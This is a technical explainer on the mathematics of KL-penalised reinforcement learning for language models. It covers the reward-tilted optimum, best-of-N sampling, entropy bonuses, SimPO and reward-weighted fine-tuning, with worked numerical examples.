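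The reward can come from the model itself. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use the reference model's log-probability for a response as its reward. Since exp(log π_ref/β) is π_ref^(1/β), the optimum is proportional to π_ref^(1 + 1/β). At β = 1 this squares the probabilities, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after normalising. Likely responses become more likely, without any new information about which ones are good. Tomihari and Sato find that the gain in true reward depends on how well that reward aligns with the model's own log-probabilities.

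### The same formula, one token at a time

A language model chooses tokens, so we need to know what π* implies for each choice. Two quantities answer this. The soft Q-value Q(s, a) is the value of choosing token a after the text s, and the soft value V(s) summarises the Q-values of all the tokens that could come next. With an entropy bonus and deterministic transitions, as in Levine's derivation but with the temperature written out, they are

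Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Here s′ is the text after adding token a, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The value after the final token is zero, so we can compute the values backwards from complete responses.

In this example, responses have two tokens and α = 1. If the first token is a, one of the two possible second tokens leads to a reward of 0 and the other to a reward of 2. If the first token is b, both lead to a reward of 1. The average reward is 1 in both cases, but the soft value is log(e⁰ + e²) ≈ 2.13 after a and log(e¹ + e¹) ≈ 1.69 after b. The optimal policy therefore chooses a with probability e^2.13/(e^2.13 + e^1.69), or about 61%.

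This is because the policy also chooses the second token. After a, it picks the continuation worth 2 about 88% of the time, so starting with a gives an average reward of 1.76. A lower temperature strengthens the preference for a, and at α = 0.25 the policy starts with a about 96% of the time.

V is the logarithm of a sum, so the number of continuations matters as well as their rewards. If ten second tokens were available after b, each leading to a reward of 1, the policy would choose a only 24% of the time. A reference model replaces this count with a weighted average. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives that version, which in the notation above is

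V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Multiplying these token probabilities gives the formula for whole responses. When the reward arrives only at the end, each token's Q-value is the soft value of the next state. When we add up the exponents, every intermediate value is therefore added once and subtracted once, leaving the final reward minus the soft value of the prompt. That soft value equals β log Z(x), so the product is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x).

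There is also a converse, which Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, adapt from earlier work on entropy-regularised learning. The optimal policy and its soft value satisfy

V(s) − V(s′) = r(s, a) − β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

for every state and token. Any policy and value function that satisfy this equation everywhere must be the optimal ones. A learner can therefore look for the optimum by reducing the mismatch between the two sides on recorded text, without having to compute the sum over all possible continuations.

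That sum is the main obstacle to using the formula directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and changing the next-token probabilities correctly requires information about all the texts that could follow. Tomihari and Sato make this precise for their power distribution. Suppose two first tokens, A and B, are equally likely, and A has one possible continuation while B has ten equally likely ones. Squaring the probabilities token by token, as a lower sampling temperature does, leaves A and B equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives A a total weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and B a total weight of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, so A has a probability of 91% after normalization. Per-token adjustments can reproduce this only if they account for how concentrated the continuations are.

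The soft value can also depend heavily on rare outcomes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers a steady group of responses, which all have a reward of 1, and an erratic group, which usually have a reward of 0 but occasionally a much higher one. If 1% of the erratic group have a reward of 5 and the rest have 0, the group's average reward is only 0.05. At β = 1, the average exponentiated reward is 2.7 for the steady group and 2.5 for the erratic one, so the tilt slightly favours the steady group. At β = 0.5, the averages are 7.4 and 221, so the tilt multiplies the erratic group's probability by about thirty times as much as the steady group's. This is optimal under the objective if the high rewards are real, but if they are mistakes by the reward model, the tilt amplifies those mistakes.

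### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and normalises the result. The formula for π* has the same structure. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward and π* as the posterior. KL-penalised training approximates this posterior, so it is a form of variational inference.

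The reading is literal for some rewards. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, a text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.1. The result is the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.5 squares these weights, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive.

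The reading also explains why the KL penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the learner had explored every possible text. The cause is the objective, which does not reward keeping a range of responses. On this view, the penalty is part of the definition of the target.

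The reading also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear can define the target as the reference model with all texts containing swear words removed, without inventing a numerical reward. Fine-tuning can move a model towards a target by changing its parameters, while sampling leaves them unchanged. One can sample from π* directly by drawing responses from the reference until one is accepted, where each is accepted with probability exp((r − r_max)/β) and r_max is the highest possible reward. In the three-response example, this accepts about 38% of draws at β = 1 and 21% at β = 0.25. If a system behaves badly, a developer can ask separately whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for the trajectories of black-box agents, though the policy can achieve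 the posterior there only if it controls every step of the trajectory.

Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without also minimising a divergence leads to collapse, whereas minimising the forward KL to a target, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Later experience supports this only in part. Dymetman cites recent work on long reasoning that recommends dropping the KL penalty as too conservative, so reward maximisation without it can evidently be useful. But Dymetman also cites growing evidence of the kind of collapse Korbak and colleagues warned about, in which models trained on 0/1 rewards become more accurate on a single attempt but solve fewer problems over many attempts, sometimes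 fewer than the base model.

The equivalence describes the optimum, but real training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes this point and adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early at the same KL divergence. It cites a finding that, at a given divergence, the penalty leads to a higher score from the reward model but no more true reward.

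Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β and doesn't yet explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula suggests part of an answer. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then π* has an expected reward σ²/β above the reference's and a KL divergence from it of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), which matches the observed pattern. However, this calculation compares finished policies at different temperatures, whereas the experiments followed a policy during training.

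### Best-of-N sampling

A much simpler way to improve a model's answers, called best-of-N, is to sample N responses from the reference model, score them all and return the one with the highest reward. It requires no training and no β. Yang and colleagues note that it often achieves a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than models trained by reinforcement learning. Best-of-N can't achieve a better trade-off than π*, so these trained models must have fallen short of the optimum.

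In the three-response example, best-of-3 returns A only when all three samples are A, which happens with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. It returns B with probability 0.387 and C with probability 0.488. Its expected reward is 1.363 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.361. The reward-tilted policy with the same divergence has β ≈ 0.94, probabilities of 0.164, 0.285 and 0.551 for A, B and C, and an expected reward of 1.387. The two policies are similar, and the KL divergence from best-of-3 to π* is only about 0.025.

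They can differ more than this, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards. Raising C's reward from 2 to 10 would not change best-of-3, but at β = 0.94 it would put almost all of π*'s probability on C.

With 0/1 rewards, best-of-N matches π* exactly at some β for every N, provided it breaks ties at random. Both policies keep the reference's proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones, and change only the success rate. The matching β depends on the difficulty of the prompt. Best-of-6 corresponds to β ≈ 0.48 when the reference is right 10% of the time, and to β ≈ 0.24 when it is right half the time.

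For richer rewards, Yang and colleagues prove under strong assumptions that the KL divergence from best-of-N to π*, divided by the response length m, goes to zero as m grows. The total divergence can still be large. They assume that each token is independent of the tokens before it, that the reward is a sum of per-token rewards, and that N grows as exp(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token. The number of samples quickly becomes impractical, since a budget of 0.1 per token and a length of 100 tokens already require about 22,000 samples.

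In numerical checks, Yang and colleagues found closer agreement between the two methods than these conditions suggest, though they used randomly drawn references and rewards rather than language models. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between the methods stayed below 0.01 for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relax the independence assumption by allowing each token to depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, provided that the reward is still a sum of local terms. They also find that, for a single choice in which no two outcomes have the same reward, the two methods match exactly only if the reward varies continuously and its cumulative distribution function (the probability that the reward is at most a given value) rises exponentially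 up to a maximum. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so with distinct rewards the match for a single token can only be approximate. In a discrete version of their example, with d equally likely tokens, the divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d².

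## Is an entropy bonus enough for language models, or is a reference model needed?

An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. This is a sensible default for a robot arm, which can usually carry on after a random movement, but a poor one for text, where a random token usually ruins the sentence. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li et al., 2025) compares the two settings. In standard simulated robot tasks, the policy sets three to six continuous controls at each step, for up to about a thousand steps. A language model makes several thousand choices from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens.

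With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy π* is proportional to exp(r/α), so the total probability of a group of responses depends on the group's size as well as its rewards. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10²⁷⁴ strings of 53 tokens. Suppose, generously, that 10⁷⁴ of them are good summaries of some text. Nonsense then outnumbers good summaries by 10²⁰⁰ to one, and the good summaries must score about 461α points higher to get half of the probability. At α = 0.05 that is 23 points, while reward models often have a range of less than ten. Under a KL penalty, the number of nonsense strings hardly matters, because the reference model gives all of them together very little probability.

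An entropy bonus also favors longer responses. If a model's entropy is 1 per token, a 200-token response has 100 more units of entropy than a 100-token response, which adds five points to its reward at α = 0.05 regardless of quality. A KL penalty doesn't have this bias, because the penalty is zero even for a long response if the model's token probabilities match the reference model's throughout.

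Small errors also compound over a long response. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppose that an entropy bonus moves a share ε of the probability at each step onto invalid tokens. The probability that a response of T tokens contains no invalid tokens is then (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 0.1%, this probability is about 60% for 512 tokens but under 2% for 4,096.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that the entropy per token of base models, which have had no instruction tuning, already rises as they generate text. Larger models did little better on prose. One explanation is that a sampled rare token becomes part of the context and derails the text that follows.

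### Deriving SimPO from the maximum-entropy optimum

Yet one successful method has no reference model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on preference pairs, as DPO does, but uses only the trained model's own probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of its loss from the maximum-entropy optimum. Taking the logarithm of π* = exp(r/α)/Z and solving for the reward gives

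r(x, y) = α log π*(y|x) + α log Z(x)

Both rewards in a Bradley–Terry comparison contain the same α log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(α log π*(y₁|x) − α log π*(y₂|x))

Replacing π* with π_θ and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives a loss with no normaliser, reward model or π_ref. DPO is derived the same way but starts from the KL-penalised optimum, so the reference model's probabilities remain in the loss.

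SimPO's full loss, for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, is

−log σ((α/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (α/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The division by length and the target margin γ don't follow from the derivation.

Dividing the log-probability by length stops long responses from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. Suppose the preferred response has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −60, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and −30. The preferred response is far less likely as a whole, but more likely per token (−1.2 against −1.5). Çağatan and Akgün interpret the division as a temperature that falls with length. However, they introduce this temperature after Z has cancelled, and Z cancels only if both responses have the same temperature. If the temperature is α/|y| from the start, the comparison at the optimum has an extra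 term, α/|y_w| − α/|y_l|. In this example the extra term is −0.03α, compared with a per-token difference of 0.3α, so SimPO comes close to that optimum but doesn't match it.

The margin γ requires the preferred response to score higher than the other by a set amount, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't include a margin. With γ = 1, two responses with equal scores would each have a 27% chance of beating the other, although the two chances should add up to 100%. γ is therefore better thought of as a training device rather than as part of the preference model.

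### What happened when the model wrote its own responses

If the maximum-entropy optimum were a good target for text, training towards it online should work too. Çağatan and Akgün tested this with Pythia, a family of open models built for research, on the TL;DR dataset, where the task is to summarise Reddit posts. They used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. The methods differed in the reward that RLOO maximised:

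- with a KL penalty, r(x, y) − β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]
- with an entropy bonus, r(x, y) − (α/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

The standard KL setting was β = 0.05 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The entropy bonus coefficient was either zero or one of six values from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini judged the results against the dataset's own summaries.

With 1B parameters and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at which KL-penalised training does well, every run with an entropy bonus over-optimised, exploiting the reward model's errors at the expense of real quality. At 10⁻⁷, runs in which the KL divergence stayed stable won around 50–55% of comparisons, compared with 30–35% for the SFT model. But training with an entropy coefficient of zero also gave a win rate of about 50%, so there is little sign that the bonus helped.

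The 2.8B model did worse. No entropy run beat the SFT model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ or 5 × 10⁻⁸, whereas the KL penalty still gave strong results at 10⁻⁶, twenty times the lower rate. For the 6.9B model, the paper's appendix plots reward and KL curves from entropy runs at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. These curves track how far the model moved but don't measure the quality of its summaries.

The entropy bonus declined and levelled off in the successful runs but rose in the over-optimised ones, so it rewarded models more as they went wrong. This doesn't establish that the bonus caused the failures, because a model drifting into incoherent text may become more random even without it.

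Smaller updates didn't solve the problem. Çağatan and Akgün's implementation of RLOO uses PPO's clipping range, which they cut from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 on the 2.8B model, but the model still over-optimised. The 1B and 2.8B models also ended at almost the same KL divergence from the reference, though only the larger one collapsed.

They then reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that it penalised randomness. At 1B, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 trained stably at 10⁻⁶, where the bonus had failed, and 0.05 was competitive with the KL penalty. At 2.8B, no setting gave a stable improvement. Small coefficients stalled learning and large ones led to over-optimisation, the reverse of the pattern at 1B. Low entropy evidently isn't a substitute for staying near a good model, since a policy can concentrate its probability on bad text.

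The experiments divide the entropy term, but not the KL penalty, by length, which weakens the comparison. For a summary of the maximum length, 53 tokens, even the largest entropy coefficient gives each unit of log-probability only about a fifth of the weight that the KL penalty does. The two methods therefore differ in strength as well as in the distribution they pull the model towards. A stronger entropy bonus would hardly help, since it pulls towards the uniform distribution, but dividing the KL penalty by length too would have made the comparison fairer.

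Each of the more than 40 configurations also ran with only one random seed, so the difference between 50% and 55% could be chance. The collapse at 2.8B is harder to attribute to chance because it occurred across all the coefficients and both learning rates. The evidence comes from one task with short outputs, one older family of models and an AI judge.

### Why SimPO can work offline

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin take the place of a reference model in SimPO. The dataset is the more convincing explanation. SimPO's loss compares two existing responses and does not directly reward entropy, whereas online training reinforces whatever the current model writes, including text unlike the reward model's training data. A fixed dataset isn't complete protection, though, and the paper cites evidence that DPO can over-optimise within a single pass through its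 data.

In DPO, the reference model contributes log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] to each comparison, which acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. During a DPO run on Pythia 1B, the average margin over each batch stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant might replace it. But batch averages hide the differences between pairs, which are the only thing a constant margin can't provide. SimPO also matched DPO's performance without a margin in the original work.

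In further runs by Çağatan and Akgün, learning rate seemed to matter more than margin. They trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with SimPO. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO, the model over-optimised at every margin they tried, and larger margins made this worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it did well. SimPO can therefore fail offline too, and part of its success may come from starting with a good model and staying close to it. Learning rate can't be the full explanation, though, since one published SimPO setup for Llama 3 used a higher rate than DPO. Running SimPO's loss on fresh pairs generated by the model being trained would help separate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

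### Entropy loss in training for reasoning

Researchers who train models on automatically checked maths and code usually face the opposite problem. Entropy falls quickly, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and progress stalls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 paper, traces the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages, whose probabilities training raises. Shen (2025) proves in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* that, for policies that can set each token's score freely, the gradient of the expected reward is never larger than twice the policy's entropy. A policy with almost no entropy has therefore almost stopped learning, whether or not it has found good answers.

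In this work, the entropy term is meant to keep the model exploring and is not expected to hold it near its starting point. Even so, the plain bonus does little. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, and its last column covers methods that reward entropy only among plausible tokens.

| Experiment | No bonus | Plain bonus | Restricted entropy term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six benchmarks | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
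| Shen, R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, six benchmarks | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five benchmarks | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |

The plain bonus is also sensitive to its coefficient. Jiang and colleagues trained a model that stayed coherent with a coefficient of 0.001. With 0.005, its entropy exploded by step 40, and it gave almost every token in the vocabulary a similar probability and wrote gibberish. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) describes the same problem, with a small coefficient barely changing entropy and a large one making it explode.

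Two experiments support the explanation based on vocabulary and length. Huang and colleagues varied the maximum response length for a 1.5B model on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Small entropy bonuses improved accuracy at 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced accuracy at 4,096 tokens and above. Shen built an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. An entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when one or five were.

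The restricted methods address this by computing entropy over fewer tokens. One version from Huang and colleagues uses the smallest set of tokens that holds 99% of the model's probability. Jiang and colleagues use a similar set, apply the entropy term only at the most uncertain positions, and penalise departures from the entropy measured at the start of training. These changes restore some of the constraint a reference model provides, since the starting model largely determines which tokens are plausible. The constraint is weaker, however, because the set of plausible tokens shifts as the model changes.

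Other work adjusts the strength of the bonus. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) argues that an adaptive coefficient makes the method effective for language models, which suggests some of the poor results came from bad tuning. When Shen compared adaptive and constant coefficients for the restricted term, test scores were similar, but the adaptive version gave shorter responses and more stable entropy. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) schedules entropy itself over a run, like a learning rate.

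More entropy isn't always better, even for exploration. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that in runs with a 3B model, reasoning performance didn't rise or fall steadily with average entropy. The average combines entropy from successful and failed attempts, and from both reasoning and formatting. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds high entropy at words such as "because" and "however", where an argument can change direction, so randomness is probably more useful there than in the middle of a phrase.

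These results support Çağatan and Akgün's view of the plain bonus, but they also show that training can succeed with no reference penalty. Huang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero throughout, and ordinary PPO still raised their 1.5B model's accuracy from 51.1% to 57.0% on MATH, and from 2.5% to 64.1% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A program checks these answers, and it remains just as reliable when the model moves away from its starting point.

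A learned reward model offers no such assurance. On a preference task, the restricted entropy term raised the 1.5B model's average reward from 3.24 to 3.88, again without a KL penalty. But Huang and colleagues used the same reward model for training and testing, and did not study over-optimisation. The higher score could reflect better responses or the failure that Çağatan and Akgün found in their summaries.

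## How does the formula turn reinforcement learning into weighted supervised learning?

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL divergence from whatever distribution produced its examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on samples from the reward-tilted policy π* would therefore move a model towards the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Drawing those samples takes a lot of compute when β is small, because rejection sampling then discards most of its draws. Sampling from the reference model takes much less compute, and in principle fine-tuning on those samples has the same effect if each one's loss has the right weight.

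### From the divergence to a weighted loss

For a single prompt x, the forward KL from the target to the model is

KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = Σ π*(y|x) log π*(y|x) − Σ π*(y|x) log π_θ(y|x)

The first sum doesn't contain θ, so training can't change it and we can drop it. The second is the usual fine-tuning loss on samples from π*. Substituting the formula for π* into it gives

loss = −Σ π_ref(y|x) [exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)] log π_θ(y|x)

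This is now an average over the reference model's responses:

loss = −E[w(x, y) log π_θ(y|x)], with y sampled from π_ref and w(x, y) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

In the earlier three-response example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the normaliser is 2.79, so the weights are about 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65. A thousand samples from the reference would contain about 500 copies of A, 300 of B and 200 of C, with total weights of 179, 292 and 529. A model that exactly minimises the weighted loss assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, the same as π*.

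The weights average to one under the reference model, because Z(x) is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Responses with weights above one become more likely, and those with weights below one become less likely. But no weight is negative, so even an example of A raises A's probability. A becomes less likely only because the examples of B and C have a larger effect and the probabilities must sum to one. PPO, in contrast, directly lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantages.

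The weights don't depend on θ, so a developer can compute them once, before training starts. The reward can come from a person, a program or another model, since no gradient has to pass through it. Because log π_θ(y|x) is a sum over tokens, every token in a response gets the same weight. If a response scores well despite a wrong step, the tokens in that step get as much weight as those in the steps that led to the high score.

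### The algorithm

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Freeze the reference model, choose β and collect a set of prompts.
2. Sample K responses to each prompt from the reference model.
3. Score every response.
4. Compute exp(r/β) for each response, and estimate Z(x) as the average of these K numbers for the prompt.
5. Divide each exponential by its prompt's estimate of Z(x) to get the weight w.
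6. Starting from a copy of the reference model, minimise the average of −w log π_θ(y|x) by gradient descent.

The weight in step 6 is the only difference from ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting a prompt's highest reward from all of that prompt's rewards before step 4 prevents numerical overflow without changing the weights.

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 0, 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which average 3.03. Dividing each exponential by this average gives weights of 0.33, 0.33, 0.90 and 2.44. If these are samples from the three-response example, the estimate of 3.03 is somewhat above the true Z of 2.79, and a larger K would reduce the error. With K = 1, the only response gets a weight of one whatever its reward, so the method just fine-tunes the reference model on its own output. A dataset with one scored response per prompt therefore needs another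 way to set the weights.

### The older route through expectation–maximisation

Researchers refitted policies to reward-weighted samples long before anyone did so with language models. In 1989 Geoffrey Hinton proposed the relative payoff procedure, which sets the probability of each choice to its share of the total payoff. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) identified conditions under which this procedure always increases the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Gradient ascent normally guarantees this only for small steps.

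The proof relates the procedure to expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. EM alternates between inferring the hidden variables from the current model and refitting the model using those inferences. To apply EM to a policy, suppose that a response succeeds with probability proportional to its reward, which must not be negative. The hidden variable is the response that led to a success.

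Write J(π) for the expected reward of policy π. In the expectation step, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a success came from response y:

q(y) = π_old(y) r(y) / J(π_old)

The maximisation step then chooses θ to maximise Σ q(y) log π_θ(y), which is supervised learning with weights proportional to the reward. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in the three-response example, J is 0.7 and q gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.43 and 0.57. Levine used the same conditioning on success to derive the maximum-entropy objective, but with a chance of success that is exponential in the reward instead of linear.

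*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) gave the method its name. Peters and Schaal wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands would move its hand as required, when many different commands produce the same movement. Each command received an immediate reward, so the problem has the same structure as text generation treated as a bandit problem.

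The word "regression" comes from the form of the robot's policy, which draws commands from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of features of the robot's state. Maximising the weighted log-probability of such a policy is the same as weighted least squares, which has an exact solution. If a robot tries commands of 1, 2 and 3 in the same state, and their normalised weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the new mean for that state is 2.5. A language model has no such exact solution, so step 6 uses gradient descent.

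Peters and Schaal tested the method on two simulated arms. After about two hours of real-time training, the three-joint arm's commands were almost identical to the analytical optimum. The seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and followed its target path almost as well, but its joint commands were further from the optimum.

### A lower bound on expected reward

The guarantee of improvement comes from a lower bound. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, give a short proof for language models. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the data. Reweighting its samples gives the expected reward of the new policy exactly:

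J(π_θ) = E₀[r(y) π_θ(y)/π₀(y)]

where E₀ averages over samples from π₀. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Setting u to the ratio π_θ/π₀ and using the fact that r is never negative gives

J(π_θ) ≥ E₀[r(y) (1 + log(π_θ(y)/π₀(y)))] = E₀[r(y) log π_θ(y)] + C

The constant C doesn't depend on θ, so maximising the bound means maximising the log-probability of the logged responses, each weighted by its reward. When π_θ = π₀, the ratio is one and the bound equals the true expected reward. Any change that raises the bound from this starting point therefore raises the expected reward by at least as much.

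In the three-response example, the bound starts at 0.70 and reaches 1.23 when the model matches q. The true expected reward of that policy is 1.57, so the bound is valid but loose. Mukherjee and colleagues expect it to be loose in practice too, because the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one can become large. Maximizing the bound also discourages decisive changes. A policy that always answered C would have an expected reward of 2, but the bound would be minus infinity because that policy gives no probability to B, which has a positive reward.

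Mukherjee and colleagues used this loss to train models to ask clarifying questions in a conversation. The probability of a whole conversation includes the probabilities of the user's replies, but these don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the loss. This leaves the log-probabilities of the model's own turns, each weighted by the reward for the whole conversation.

### Linear or exponential weights?

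The lower bound gives weights that are linear in the reward, while the forward KL to π* gives exponential weights. The two weightings respond differently to changes in reward scale. The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C after one exact fit with each, starting from the same reference.

| Rewards for A, B, C | Linear weights | Exponential weights, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.43, 0.57 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
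| 1, 2, 3 | 0.29, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 9, 10, 11 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0, 0.43, 0.57 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 |

Adding a constant to every reward makes linear weights more equal and slows learning, while doubling every reward leaves them unchanged. Exponential weights, like π*, change when the rewards are doubled but not when a constant is added. In this respect they suit a learned reward model better, because its zero point is arbitrary and some of its scores may be negative.

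When rewards are 0 or 1, linear weighting keeps the correct responses and discards the rest, so an exact fit gives the filtered model.

Linear weights have an advantage when the same response can receive different scores. A response's average linear weight is proportional to its average reward, which is what we want to maximise, whereas its average exponential weight also depends on the spread of its scores. Peters and Schaal required only that a transformed reward be non-negative, rise or fall strictly with the original and have a finite integral, and they assumed that such a transformation leaves the best policy unchanged. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample. One action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.67. Replacing each reward r with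 3^r, which is equivalent to using exponential weights with β ≈ 0.91, raises the averages to 3 for the first action and 3.67 for the second, so a learner with these weights would come to prefer the second action even though its average reward is lower.

This is the bridge problem again. When the cause is an inconsistent judge, averaging several scores for a response before exponentiating would reduce it.

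### Exponential weights from a limit on change

The 2007 paper already used exponential weights as a practical device. Peters and Schaal needed positive weights, but their rewards had no lower limit, so they used the transformation τ exp(−τr). As printed, it falls as r rises, so r acts as a cost. After each round, their algorithm set τ to one divided by the weighted average cost. As the robot improved and its costs fell, τ rose and the weights became more selective. In a one-dimensional example, adjusting τ this way made learning about four times as fast as keeping it fixed.

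*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altun, 2010) derives exponential weights from a limit on how far the new behaviour can move from the observed data, as measured by KL divergence (another name for relative entropy). Peters, Mülling and Altun introduced this limit because policy updates often lose information about past experience, which can make learning converge too early or produce implausible solutions.

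In the bandit case, the problem is to maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π ‖ μ) ≤ ε, where μ is the data source. As with a limit on divergence from the reference model, the solution is an exponential tilt, here proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/η). Nobody has to guess the temperature η. It is the number that minimises

ηε + η log E_μ[exp(r/η)]

and a computer can find it from the scored samples. If μ is the reference in the three-response example, a limit of 0.1 gives η ≈ 1.83, and a limit of 0.32 gives η ≈ 1. If every reward becomes ten times as large, η does too, and the weights stay the same. Fixing the size of the change therefore removes the sensitivity to reward scale that a fixed β has. In problems with many steps, the exponent contains the reward plus the resulting change in value, which is a form of advantage.

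### Dropping the normaliser

Many implementations leave out the normaliser Z(x) and use exp(r/β) as the weight. For a single prompt, this is harmless because it multiplies the loss by a constant. Fan proves the equivalence with the forward KL for a fixed prompt, then writes the practical loss as a sum over prompts without Z(x).

Over many prompts, the unnormalised loss is, apart from a constant,

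E_x[Z(x) KL(π*(·|x) ‖ π_θ(·|x))]

where E_x averages over prompts. If the model can match π* on every prompt, every divergence can reach zero and the factors Z(x) don't affect the result. If it can't, or if training stops early, it will fit the prompts with large Z(x) more closely at the expense of the others. Štrupl and colleagues note the equivalent effect for linear weights, where the error in each state counts in proportion to how often the policy visits the state and how high its value is.

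Suppose a model has to use the same probability of a formal answer for two prompts, and the reference model gives formal and casual answers 50% each. For the first prompt, the formal answer scores 3 and the casual answer scores 1. For the second, the formal answer scores 0 and the casual answer scores 1. At β = 1, the optimal probability of a formal answer is 88% for the first prompt and 27% for the second.

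With normalised weights, the two prompts count equally, and the best shared probability is 57%. Without the normaliser, the first prompt counts about six times as much as the second, and the best shared probability is 80%. Subtracting 2 from both scores for the first prompt changes no predicted preference and leaves π* unchanged, but it lowers the shared probability under the unnormalised loss from 80% to 55%.

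The weighting between prompts therefore depends partly on the reward model's arbitrary zero point for each prompt. Low temperatures magnify this effect. At β = 0.1, adding one point to all of a prompt's rewards multiplies its weight by about 22,000.

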